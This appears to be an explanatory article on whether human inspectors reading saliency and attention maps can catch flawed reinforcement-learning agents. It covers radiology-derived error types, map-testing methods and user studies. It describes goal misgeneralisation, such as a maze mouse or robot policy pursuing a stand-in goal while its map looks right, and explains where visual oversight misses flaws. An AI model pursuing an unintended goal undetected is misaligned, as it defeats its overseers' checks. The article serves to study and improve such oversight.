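# Can human inspectors reliably catch flawed agent policies by reading visual explanations?

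## The inspector's task and three ways to miss a flaw

Visual inspection of AI agents is a kind of quality control in which a person, the inspector, looks at pictures of what an agent responded to when it acted and judges whether it works for the right reasons. The pictures are mostly coloured overlays on a game screen or camera image. Developers use them because the agents run on neural networks, whose internal numbers nobody can interpret just by reading them, and because a high score does not prove that an agent has learned what its makers wanted. Inspectors can also make mistakes and approve a flawed agent. It matters when the mistake happens, because an inspector who never looked in the right place needs different help from one who looked there but dismissed what they saw. Psychologists and radiologists have studied the corresponding mistake in reading X-rays for over fifty years, and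 most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

### Agents and their flaws

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning that works by trial and reward. At each time step, the agent receives information about its situation (the state), chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number that rates the immediate result (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The agent picks its actions by a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to make the sum of the rewards, called the return, as large as possible. If the agent gets only part of the information about its state, that part is called an observation.

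One example is the maze task in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). The agent observes a 128×128-pixel image of a small maze and can move up, down, left or right. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal object, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other step. An episode, which is one run from start to finish, ends when the agent reaches the object or after 200 steps.

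A policy is flawed if it relies on the wrong information, ignores information it needs, or pursues a goal its designers did not intend. A flawed policy can still score well. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) gives an example of the first flaw in Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Researchers added "hint pixels" to the game screen, and one agent learned to rely on them. In ordinary video, it played almost exactly like an agent without the flaw, so viewers would not have noticed the problem.

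A policy can also fail to respond to something it needs. For example, a driving agent trained on roads where hardly anyone crossed might steer and brake the same way whether or not a pedestrian is in the camera image. Experiments have found milder cases. Brown and Young trained agents to fetch an object of a fixed colour and shape, then put them in mazes with pairs of objects. Shape generally affected the agents' choice of object more than colour did, and black had the least effect of any feature. An agent that learned to fetch a black cross may therefore barely respond to the black, which does no harm until a red cross appears in the maze.

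The wrong goal is harder to spot from outside because the agent looks competent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which in training is usually in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to find the cheese or to go to the corner, and the two policies behave alike as long as the cheese is there. If the cheese is moved, a corner-seeking mouse still runs expertly through the maze, but to an empty corner. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skill in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing a stand-in for the intended goal.

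A little arithmetic shows how such a policy gets through training. Scale the return so that it runs from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training mazes in which the cheese lies away from the corner. In all the other mazes the corner-seeker does as well as any mouse could. In the remaining mazes it loses at most 1 each time, so its average return falls short of the best possible by at most α. If training accepts any policy within a tolerance ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, the corner-seeker qualifies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran the experiment. With standard training on a fixed random mix of mazes, the flaw persisted until the cheese lay elsewhere in about one maze in ten. (In a variant where the cheese normally sits on a dish and the mouse may learn to seek the dish, one maze in a hundred was enough to prevent it.)

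The wrong goal can also come from an earlier task. When Brown and Young trained agents on one goal object and then on another, the agents still preferred features of the first object, even where the second object lacked those features. An inspector who knows only the latest task could easily fail to consider these earlier preferences.

### What reaches the inspector

Visual explanations are images or videos meant to show a person why an agent acted as it did. The inspector typically gets still frames or a short video with a translucent layer of colour on top. In a saliency map, the colour marks the parts of the input that most affect the agent's output. An attention map looks much the same, but its colour shows how much weight the network's own attention layer gives to each region of the input. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that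 reinforcement learning researchers have used saliency maps mainly as an exploratory tool. In practice, this means someone forms an impression from the overlay, with no fixed standard for passing or failing the agent.

Some of these flaws are easier to see than others. Reliance on hint pixels should be the easiest, because it should produce a bright patch where there is nothing worth responding to. Blindness leaves the pedestrian uncoloured, and an uncoloured area doesn't attract attention. With a wrong goal, the colour may be in the right place. If the cheese is in the corner and the corner lights up, the picture fits both the sound mouse and the flawed one. The same is true of a lit square that holds both the cheese and the dish. An inspector can distinguish the policies only in a frame where the cheese is away from the corner or the dish, whichever the flawed mouse might be seeking.

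At the end of the inspection, the inspector either passes the agent as sound or reports it as flawed. The miss rate is the share of flawed cases that inspectors pass, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that they report. To measure either rate, an experimenter has to know beforehand which cases are flawed, so most experiments use planted flaws, which are defects that researchers put into an agent on purpose.

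### Looking, recognising, deciding

An inspector who misses a flaw may never have looked at the telltale spot, or may have studied it for ten seconds and decided it was fine. The answer is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show why the inspector missed the flaw. In 1978, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody found a way to separate these cases by recording the eye movements of radiologists searching chest X-ray films for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. Eyes move in jumps, about four per second in ordinary viewing, and rest briefly between them. An eye tracker records where each rest, called a fixation, falls and how long it lasts.

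Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, set out the sorting rule:

- If the radiologist never fixated the missed nodule, the miss is a search error.
- If the eyes came within 2.8 degrees of it (about 3 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away) but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, it is a recognition error. The nodule never stood out from the background.
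- If they stayed longer than that, it is a decision error. The radiologist took in the nodule and wrongly dismissed it.

About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so the radiologist had looked at the nodule in about 70% of them. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, report similar proportions from a variety of later studies.

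*Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981) offers some support for reading a long look as a considered rejection. The researchers counted how often radiologists fixated a nodule, jumped at least 5 degrees away to another part of the film, and came back, as if to compare the suspicious spot with normal anatomy. Of the nodules that radiologists fixated but did not report, 86% drew such a comparison. On films without nodules, only 1.7% of eye movements fitted the pattern, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the second is a share of movements, not nodules. The experiment was also small, with four radiologists and six nodule images. Even so, a radiologist who went back for a second look had probably noticed something.

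According to Carmody and colleagues, up to 30% of small abnormalities on chest films go unreported. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* cites an estimated error rate of 33% on abnormal chest exams. If radiologists miss 30 of 100 nodules, the shares above imply that they never look at 9 (30% of the misses), fail to recognise 7.5 (25%) and dismiss 13.5 (45%).

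| Step | Nodules that reach it | Lost at this step | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | 100 | 9 | 91 / 100 = 0.91 |
| Recognising | 91 | 7.5 | 83.5 / 91 ≈ 0.92 |
| Deciding | 83.5 | 13.5 | 70 / 83.5 ≈ 0.84 |

Multiplying the three chances gives 0.70, the share of nodules that end up in the report. The other 30% are missed, even though no step looks alarming by itself.

The chain also shows how much fixing one step would help. Suppose radiologists looked at every nodule. The 9 nodules they used to miss by not looking would still have to pass the other two steps, and at the same rates only about 7 would. The miss rate would fall from 30% to 23%. Perfect recognition would lower it to about 24%, and perfect decisions to 16.5%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a nodule missed at the first step is probably harder than average at the next.

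Real readers differ so much at each step that an average chance of success is a poor guide to how any particular inspector will do. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported a study of chest CT, in which the reader scrolls through a stack of X-ray slices. Each radiologist's gaze covered between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules (55% to 91%). Of the nodules their gaze covered, radiologists recognised and accepted between 47% (47 of 100) and 83% (103 of 124). Overall, the weakest result was 47 of the 157 nodules and the strongest was 114.

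### How firm the categories are

The dividing line between recognition and decision errors is the shakiest part of the scheme. Brunyé and colleagues set the cut-off at 600 milliseconds of attention, Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, sets it at about half a second, and Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation*, set it at a full second. A radiologist who attends to a nodule for 700 milliseconds and doesn't report it has made a decision error by the first two cut-offs and a recognition error by the third. A single cut-off also doesn't suit every observer. Williams and Drew note that experts dwell on nodules for less time than trainees do, and that more of the experts' misses are therefore classed as recognition errors. This could reflect a real difference in how experts fail, but it could equally mean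 that they think faster.

Matthew Cain and colleagues tried to derive the cut-off from data instead. According to Williams and Drew, Cain's team recorded thousands of trials of a search task with several targets and got a cut-off roughly a quarter of the value usual in medical research. They found little sign of two distinct kinds of error on either side of it. The data better fitted a model in which evidence builds up gradually while the eyes rest on an item, until there is enough for an answer. In that model, recognition errors and decision errors are two ends of one scale.

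Identifying search errors also depends on an assumption about how far from the point of fixation a person can still see the target, though these errors seem more clear-cut because a person either looked or did not. Carmody and colleagues used 3 degrees. Wu and Wolfe cite one study of faint nodules that found the most effective radius was 3.5 degrees, and another in which detection had dropped by half at 5 degrees. Bigger or clearer targets are visible from further away.

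The shares, for their part, belong to the kind of image. Wolfe describes the traditional view as being that the three errors are about equally common in films of bone, breast and lung, which already differs from 30, 25 and 45. The newer formats depart further, according to the studies that Williams and Drew collect:

- In chest CT, decision errors made up a relatively small proportion.
- In 3D colonography, a simulated flight through the patient's colon, most errors were recognition errors and search errors hardly occurred.
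- In breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of slices through the breast, misses of tiny calcium specks split evenly between search and recognition, while misses of larger masses were mostly recognition errors.

Decision errors plausibly drop because slices separate structures that overlap on a flat film, which makes a finding less ambiguous once somebody has seen it. Researchers disagree about what replaces those errors. Wu and Wolfe suspect that search errors grow, because readers have much more to look through and are in a hurry. But *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, found that misses on which the reader's gaze had never rested were rare. Anyone applying the scheme to a new kind of picture should keep the three categories but not assume the same percentages.

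### From chest films to agents

The categories carry over naturally. Suppose the saliency map correctly colours the hint pixels that the Breakout agent relies on. An inspector who follows the ball and never looks at those pixels makes a search error. One whose eyes pass over them on the way to the paddle, but who doesn't notice them, makes a recognition error. One who notices them but concludes that they are part of the score display makes a decision error.

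In agent review, a flaw can be missed before any of these errors occur, because the map or the chosen frames may never show it. The map may not colour the hint pixels, or the cheese may be in the corner in every selected frame. Medical imaging has partial counterparts. *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks* separates the limits of the imaging system, which can make an anomaly hard to see, from the limits of the eye and brain, which lead people to miss an anomaly in plain view. Williams and Drew point out that, under Kundel's rule, a radiologist who never scrolls to the slice with the abnormality makes a search error, just like one who has the slice on screen but looks elsewhere, although the causes are probably different. The first radiologist could have scrolled to the slice, but an agent's inspector often gets a fixed selection of clips and cannot look at others.

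With this loss included, the chance of catching a flaw is the chance that the material shows it, multiplied by the chances of looking, recognising and deciding correctly. Suppose the material shows the flaw for 80 of 100 flawed agents, and the inspector catches 70% of those, as the radiologists did in the worked example. The inspector then catches 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of all the flawed agents and misses 44%. Even an inspector who made no mistakes would miss the 20% whose flaws the material doesn't show.

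A nodule on a chest film offers a single chance to catch it, while a flaw in a policy may show up in frame after frame. If each of five frames gave an independent 70% chance of catching the flaw, the inspector would miss only about one flaw in four hundred. But the chances are far from independent, and repetition probably helps most with looking and least with deciding. Someone who mistakes the hint pixels for a score display in the first frame will make the same mistake in the fifth.

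In radiology, the task closest to watching agent video is viewing a simulated flight through the colon. Phillips, Boone and colleagues, in *Method for tracking eye gaze during interpretation of endoluminal 3D CT colonography*, had to develop a method for abnormalities that move and change size on the screen, as objects do in a game or on a road. If agent review resembled this task, recognition would be the main concern. But the study had only six inexperienced readers and eight clips of under thirty seconds, and viewers have fewer places to look in a tunnel than on a game screen, so it is little more than a reason to test recognition in agent review.

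The comparison with radiologists is weakest in what the inspector is looking for. A radiologist searching for lung nodules knows what a nodule looks like, but an agent's inspector may have no picture of the flaw, only the instruction to notice if something is off. Research on visual search suggests that this makes the task much harder. Williams and Drew report that people search best when they have a precise cue, such as a picture of the target, and less well when they have only a word or a category. In laboratory work that Wu and Wolfe describe, people searched for three specific images and, at the same time, for any member of three broad categories such as animals or hats. They found the specific images easily but missed over 30% of the category targets. "Anything the agent should not be using" is a far broader category than any of these, so the radiologists' figures may well overstate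 how reliably an agent's inspector would catch flaws. Flawed agents may also be more or less common among the cases inspected than disease is among patients, and that difference would itself affect the miss rate.

No published study appears to have tracked people's eyes while they read an agent's saliency maps, although such evidence would settle much of this. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Guo and colleagues compared agents' saliency maps in Atari games with human gaze in 2021, and found that the maps grew more like human gaze during training as the agents played better. That comparison doesn't show where an inspector looks when checking a map.

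Asking inspectors afterwards where they looked is unreliable. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then, on some trials, clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. Inspectors may likewise sincerely believe they checked a spot they never looked at, so we still don't know how often they miss agents' flaws through search, recognition or decision errors.

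## Checking that the map can show the flaw

A map can miss a flaw because it is wrong about which parts of the screen the agent responds to, or because the flaw doesn't appear even on an accurate map. Developers can test a map's accuracy by computer before any inspector sees it, and they can often predict from how a method works which flaws its maps will miss.

### Blurring the screen piece by piece

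One popular way to make a saliency map is to spoil a small part of the picture and measure how much the agent's output changes. Researchers call this perturbation. In the version that *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* introduced, the spoiling is a blur:

1. Run the policy on the current game frame, cropped and shrunk to 80×80 pixels, and record its logits. These are raw scores, one for each action, that the network converts into probabilities.
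2. Blur a small round patch of the frame, with the blur fading out towards the edge.
3. Run the policy again on the blurred frame and record the new logits.
4. Give the patch the score S = ½‖change in logits‖². In other words, square the change in each logit, add up the squares and halve the total.
5. Move five pixels along and repeat. The whole frame takes 16 × 16 = 256 runs, and the scores then become the colours of the map.

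Suppose an agent has three possible actions, with logits (2.0, 0.5, −1.0). Blurring the ball changes them to (1.2, 0.9, −0.7). The logits move by 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, so S = ½ × (0.64 + 0.16 + 0.09) = 0.445. Blurring a patch of background gives (1.9, 0.5, −1.0), so S = ½ × 0.01 = 0.005. The ball's score is 89 times the background's. Blurring the ball lowers the probability of the agent's most likely action from 79% to 53%, while blurring the background lowers it only to 77%.

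Blurring the ball mostly makes its position uncertain. A grey square would hide the ball equally well, but it would also add edges and a colour that the network might react to. Many agents also estimate future reward, and applying the same method to that estimate gives a second map, which can look quite different from the first.

However, the formula can give a high score to a patch that has no influence on the agent's action. Suppose blurring a third patch raises every logit by 1, to (3.0, 1.5, 0.0). The patch's score is ½ × 3 = 1.5, the highest of the three, so the inspector would see a bright patch. But the action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, which haven't changed, so the agent acts exactly as before.

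### Keeping only what affects the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to remove such patches. They illustrate the problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Older methods coloured White's queen, which has no part in the trap, because taking it off the board changes the value of every move. They also coloured a black pawn whose removal only made a different bishop move more attractive.

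SARFA converts the action values into shares that add up to 1, then measures two changes when a feature is removed. Δp is the drop in the chosen action's share. D is how much the relative shares of the other actions change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. SARFA then converts D into K = 1/(1 + D), which is on a similar scale to Δp. K is 1 if the other actions keep their relative shares and falls towards 0 as those shares change. The final score, S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp), is low if either K or Δp is low.

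With the logits from the example standing in for action values, the two formulas rank the patches differently:

| Blurred patch | Logits afterwards | ½‖change‖² | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (1.2, 0.9, −0.7) | 0.445 | 0.257 | 0.999 | 0.41 |
| Background | (1.9, 0.5, −1.0) | 0.005 | 0.017 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Patch that raises every logit by 1 | (3.0, 1.5, 0.0) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

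In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five perturbation methods. None of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the score display, though the other methods regularly did. The display is a good guide to how well the game is going but not to the next move. SARFA therefore suits an inspector who wants to know why the agent turned left, but could mislead one who wants to know why it rates its position so highly.

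The evidence for SARFA is also less relevant to finding flaws than it looks. Puri and colleagues had three strong players mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched those marks better than older maps did. The maps also helped other players solve puzzles. But the agent being explained was Stockfish, which plays chess extremely well, so a good map of what it responds to should agree with experts. A flawed agent responds to things that no expert would mark, and a map that always agreed with experts would hide the flaw.

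### Gradients, relevance and built-in attention

A gradient map uses calculus instead of blurring to work out how much the network's output would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. It is quick to compute, but the changes that affect the network most may not resemble anything that could happen in the game, and the maps are often hard to read. Puri and colleagues add that noise too faint for a person to see can distort the maps.

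*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) applies layer-wise relevance propagation to agents that play Pacman. The method starts with the network's value for the chosen action and divides it among the neurons that fed into it, according to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's own inputs, and continues back to the pixels. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, one common rule ignores the negative contribution and assigns the inputs 4.5, 1.5 and 0, which still add up to 6.

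In Pacman, this rule coloured nearly every object on the screen. Huber's team therefore changed it in the convolutional layers, which pick out local shapes, so that the largest contributor gets the whole 6 between those layers. The new maps concentrated on the area around the player and were much easier to read. But the new rule is risky for finding flaws, because an unwanted cue that contributed almost as much as the largest would get nothing.

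Those methods all explain a finished network from outside. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built the map into the agent instead. Their network divides the frame into a 27×20 grid and gives the cells weights that sum to 1. The part that chooses actions receives only a weighted sum of the cells' contents, so it gets almost no information from a cell whose weight is near zero. The agent does this four times per step with a separate set of weights each time, and each set is an attention map.

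The researchers tested whether the dark areas were unused by setting every attention weight below a tenth of the largest to zero. The agents scored about as well as before in all four games they tried. The researchers also pasted an extra fish into the underwater shooting game Seaquest, where fish never appeared in training. The attention map highlighted the fish, and the agent moved towards it and fired. When the fish didn't disappear, because it was only pasted into the picture, the agent turned back and fired again.

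This is better evidence than most maps have, but it has limits. The network's layers have already mixed neighbouring pixels and earlier frames into each cell, so a bright cell doesn't prove that the agent used what is visible there now. Bright cells also show only which information got through, not what the agent did with it. And developers have to design the agent this way from the start, so the method doesn't help with an agent that somebody else has already trained.

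### Does the map depend on what the agent learned?

A map can look sensible before the agent has learned anything. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared blur maps for six Atari games with a model of where expert players look. Maps from untrained networks had a correlation of 0.17 with human gaze, and training raised it only to 0.32. Networks with random weights still react to edges and bright objects, which are often what matters in a simple game.

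Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check for this in 2018. The tester replaces the weights in the network's output layer with random numbers, draws the map again and measures how similar it is to the original. The tester then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until every layer is random. If the map hardly changes when a layer is randomised, it cannot be showing what that layer learned.

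Huber, Weitz and colleagues ran the check on their Pacman maps with 1,000 game states. The maps did depend on the learned weights, but they poorly reflected the last two layers, which are fully connected and combine the shapes found by the convolutional layers into a value for each action. As a result, the maps did not distinguish between actions, so a map explaining "left" would look much like one explaining "right". An inspector could use them to see roughly what the network had detected on the screen, but not why it chose one move over another.

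The blur method had a similar problem in the 2021 benchmark, where scrambling the output layer changed its maps little. Huber, Limmer and André tried two repairs to find out why. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, but scoring only the change in the chosen action made the maps far more dependent on the output layer. The weakness was therefore in the formula, which adds up changes across all actions, and developers can fix it by changing one line.

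A map can pass this check, which shows that it depends on the network, and still mark the wrong pixels. In the benchmark, Huber and colleagues tested for this by covering the whole screen and uncovering it about 1% at a time, starting with the pixels the map rated highest. If the map is right, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. They scored each map by how fast this happened and used randomly generated maps as a baseline.

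No method did best in every case, and the results depended heavily on what covered the screen. In Pac-Man, SARFA scored 1.70 against 0.06 for random maps when the cover was black. When the cover was random noise, SARFA did worse than random maps, scoring −0.74 against −0.22. The team then remade the SARFA maps by damaging the picture with noise instead of black. The new maps scored 1.12 in the noise test, the best result for that game, but only about the same as random maps in the black test. A perturbation map shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of damage, and the agent may be sensitive to different pixels under another kind.

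Huber and colleagues also mention that researchers often adjust a method's settings by hand until the maps look reasonable. This is a bad way to choose settings for finding flaws, because a developer who expects the agent to watch the ball will stop adjusting once the map highlights the ball, and may by then have removed the sign of a flaw. A safer approach is to choose the settings by testing them on agents with planted flaws and counting how often the map highlights the planted cue.

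### Flaws that a single frame cannot show

Even a map that passes every test has blind spots:

- **Memory.** The blur method blurs only the current frame, so whatever the agent has retained from earlier frames stays intact. One Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, yet the map showed almost no colour on the ball while the agent lined up its winning shot. The researchers concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked against a predictable opponent. But an agent that had followed the ball earlier and remembered its course could produce the same picture.
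- **Things that are absent.** Blurring an empty stretch of road leaves it looking the same. It scores zero even if the agent is accelerating because the road is empty. Both Mott and colleagues and Puri and colleagues point out that perturbation cannot reveal this kind of decision.
- **Duplicate cues.** SARFA and the blur method test one feature at a time. If an agent can work out its move from either the ball or the hint pixels, blurring one of them may change little because the other is still there, and both may stay dark.
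- **Inputs with no place in the image.** A simulated arm may rely on its own joint angles, and a robot may rely on the wording of its instructions. Neither can light up on a camera image.
- **Wrong goals that use the right objects.** As with the mouse and the cheese, an accurate map may fit both the intended goal and the wrong one.

Developers can close some of these gaps by blurring earlier frames as well, or by blurring two objects at once. Adding an object to an empty area would test whether the emptiness mattered. No change to the map will show that an agent has the wrong goal, so the inspector needs to see the agent in a different scene.

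### Measuring attention over the course of training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures saliency across a fixed set of 50 frames instead of judging single pictures. The researchers label the objects in the frames, add up the saliency inside each object and average it over the frames to get that object's share of the agent's attention. They repeat the measurement throughout training to see how the shares develop. Since the frames stay the same, any change must come from the network.

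In Breakout, all four learning algorithms in the study first shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle. Later, DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, while A2C and PPO stayed at around 20%. QR-DQN still reached about the same game score as A2C and PPO, so the difference didn't show in the score. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while A2C and PPO agents played as before. Changing the colour of the score display and a wall affected none of the agents.

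The colour change makes this result convincing. An attention share of 60% might be harmless, or an artefact of the method, but if play collapses when a colour changes, the agent plainly has a weakness. The team also found the same reliance on bricks with three other saliency methods. A Pong experiment also linked attention to behaviour. Agents trained with a second ball that earned no reward kept attending to it, and in later tests they still sometimes chased it.

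The method can also cover inputs from outside the image. In one task, a simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The agents relied more on data on the arm's own position than on vision, which works as long as the buttons never move. When the researchers shifted the buttons by 10 centimetres at random during training, agents paid significantly more attention to them. This fits the idea that the original agents had memorised the positions. But the agents trained with moving buttons also performed far worse (an average score of −4.5 against 76.4), so the comparison is partly between agents that had mastered their task and agents that hadn't.

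The main drawback for an inspector is that somebody has to list the objects beforehand. An agent that relied on hint pixels at the top of the screen would look normal if nobody had listed that area. Reporting how much of the map's highlighting falls outside all listed objects would be an easy safeguard.

### Attention maps of robot policies

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. These models are built on ones trained to connect pictures with text, and they contain attention layers, so developers can draw attention maps without adding anything to the model. People can easily read a lot into these maps. *WorldGuide* (2026), which presents a training method for such robots, shows attention falling on the objects to be handled and concludes that this provides "high interpretability" and explains why the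 model generalises well.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six robot policies by swapping the positions of the object named in the instruction and another object. Five policies almost always closed the gripper where the named object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, and reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 attempts. Yet π0.5's attention from the object's name was 6.4 times the image average at the object's new location. π0.5 has a flaw like the corner-seeking mouse's, but its attention map looks right even after the object moves, so the equivalent of moving the cheese doesn't reveal the flaw on the map.

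To find the cause, the researchers blocked parts of the network. The instruction can influence the arm through the image, by marking the patches that show the named object, or directly. By a stricter count, which left out reaches that might have been luck, the unmodified policy succeeded 29 times in 200. Successes fell to 0 when the researchers blocked the route through the image and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route. So π0.5 did use the image, but the direct route usually overrode it and sent the arm back to the old location.

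An attention map would not have revealed this problem. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the successes, but attention from the action part of the network to the moved object hardly changed. Ordinary testing would also have missed the problem. With every object in its usual place, both routes led to the same spot, so the policy reached the right object in 199 of 200 attempts even with the direct route blocked.

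Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *VLA-Trace* between where a policy attends and whether it follows the instruction. They studied π0.5 and another policy, OpenVLA, on two-part tasks such as turning on a stove and then putting a coffee pot on it. Attention moved from the stove to the pot at about the right time. But when the researchers changed the object named in the instruction, the robots often continued with the original task.

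The two policies also used their instructions differently. When the researchers stopped the action part of π0.5 from reading the instruction, its success rate stayed at 96% or higher on three of four sets of tasks but fell from 93.5% to 39% on the longest tasks. The same change reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero on all four sets. In the camera image, both policies attended to the robot and the relevant objects, but π0.5 spread its attention broadly while OpenVLA concentrated it on fewer spots. Shi and colleagues link this contrast to differences in how the policies use images and instructions. An inspector with only the overlays would see the contrast but could hardly tell from it that π0.5 can often succeed without reading the instruction at that stage, while OpenVLA cannot.

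Better maps may help if researchers test them for the right thing. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) adds noise to irrelevant parts of the image and compares how much an intervention-based map and attention maps change. The intervention-based map was more stable, with a similarity to its original of 0.995 against 0.959. But stability alone proves little, because a map that never changed would score a perfect 1. The paper also measures whether the map changes when the robot's action does, which is closer to what an inspector needs.

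Attention may be more useful when tracked over time than when viewed as a single image. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) tracked how much attention four robot policies gave to the named objects, the strongest distractor, the gripper and everything else. A program compared the attention pattern in each simulated kitchen run with that of a successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stopped the robot if the pattern kept deviating for three seconds. It stopped 106 of 118 failing runs and wrongly stopped 3–5% of successful ones. Used alone, the share of attention on the named objects caught 40–82% of failures, depending on the policy.

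In most of the 12 failures that the program missed, attention was on the right object, but the robot failed to grasp or place it properly. Guo and colleagues saw something similar in Ms. Pac-Man, where agents' maps resembled human gaze more closely just before the agent lost a life than at other times. The agent responded to the ghost but ran into it anyway. Inspectors would pass these runs if they judged them by the overlay, but would at least see the failures if they watched the plain video.

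## What happened when people were asked to find flawed agents

Few researchers have tested whether visual explanations help people find flawed agents. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study. Most earlier studies asked people to predict the agent's next action, which is a different skill from noticing a flaw in the agent.

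The experiments that come closest to inspection asked people either to pick the flawed agent from a pair or to say what an agent was trying to do. People picked out the flawed agent fairly well when they had the right pictures. They were much worse at identifying an agent's goal, and saliency maps helped little or not at all.

### Picking the flawed agent from a pair

The earliest of these experiments used the Breakout agent with hint pixels. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* encoded the preferred move of a strong "expert" agent as a pattern of pixels at the top of each frame, then trained a new agent to copy the expert, which it could do just by reading the pattern. A second new agent had the same training but with random hint pixels, so it had to watch the game. Both new agents scored at least as well as human players.

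At Oregon State University, 31 students watched a video of each agent and said which had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

| | Chose the sound agent | Chose the hint-pixel agent | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain video | 11 (35.5%) | 15 (48.4%) | 5 (16.1%) |
| Video with saliency map | 18 (58.1%) | 8 (25.8%) | 5 (16.1%) |

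The maps seem to have helped, but 13 of the 31 students still didn't choose the sound agent. The researchers also asked what each agent mainly relied on. With the maps, 21 students named the hint pixels for the flawed agent. Only 18 chose the sound agent, so at least three students made a decision error, because they saw that the flawed agent relied on the hint pixels but still didn't think it was less robust. The other ten named something else, sometimes the ball, which the map also highlighted in some frames.

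Some of the improvement may just come from a second look, because everyone saw the plain videos first and no group watched them twice. The experiment also used only one pair of agents, and hint pixels are probably the easiest kind of flaw to see on a saliency map. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that this was the only case in which the researchers verified their saliency method, and that they had put the feature there themselves.

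*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes a better-controlled test with Space Invaders, a game in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at rows of aliens and shelters behind barriers. The researchers trained one agent with the ship's part of the screen masked, so it never saw its own position. It needed 160 million game steps of training to reach an average score almost equal to the sound agent's.

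Participants saw counterfactual images instead of saliency maps. A counterfactual image is a game frame altered to show what would have to be different for the agent to choose another action. For example, an agent that moves left and shoots might move right if one of the aliens were gone. A neural network generated the altered frames, changing as little as possible, and the display highlighted the differences. Moving the ship can't affect an agent that can't see it, so that agent's ship should stay in the same place in every image.

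Each participant went through the same steps:

1. Play Space Invaders for five minutes.
2. Watch each agent play a full game, then say which one has a malfunctioning sensor and whether it is blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.
3. Look at ten frames from each agent, in mixed order, with the altered version and the highlights beside each one. Tick the objects that the agent seems to pay attention to.
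4. Look at a chart of those ticks for each agent and answer the questions from step 2 again.

Of the 30 people who saw the generated images, 17 (57%) picked the flawed agent after watching the videos and 27 (90%) after seeing the images. None of them identified the flaw itself after the videos, but 18 (60%) did after the images.

Another 30 people did the same task with real game frames. For each original frame, a program searched 25 million stored frames for those that led to a different action, and picked the one that the agent's network represented most similarly to the original. Many of these nearest-neighbour images looked very different from the original, with aliens added or missing all over the screen. In one example from the flawed agent, the ship had moved, which hid what people needed to notice.

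In this group, correct picks fell from 19 (63%) to 14 (47%), though the drop could be chance (p = 0.14). The number of people who couldn't tell rose from two to seven, while the number who picked the wrong agent stayed at nine, so the images probably confused people more than they misled them. Five people (17%) named the flaw, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

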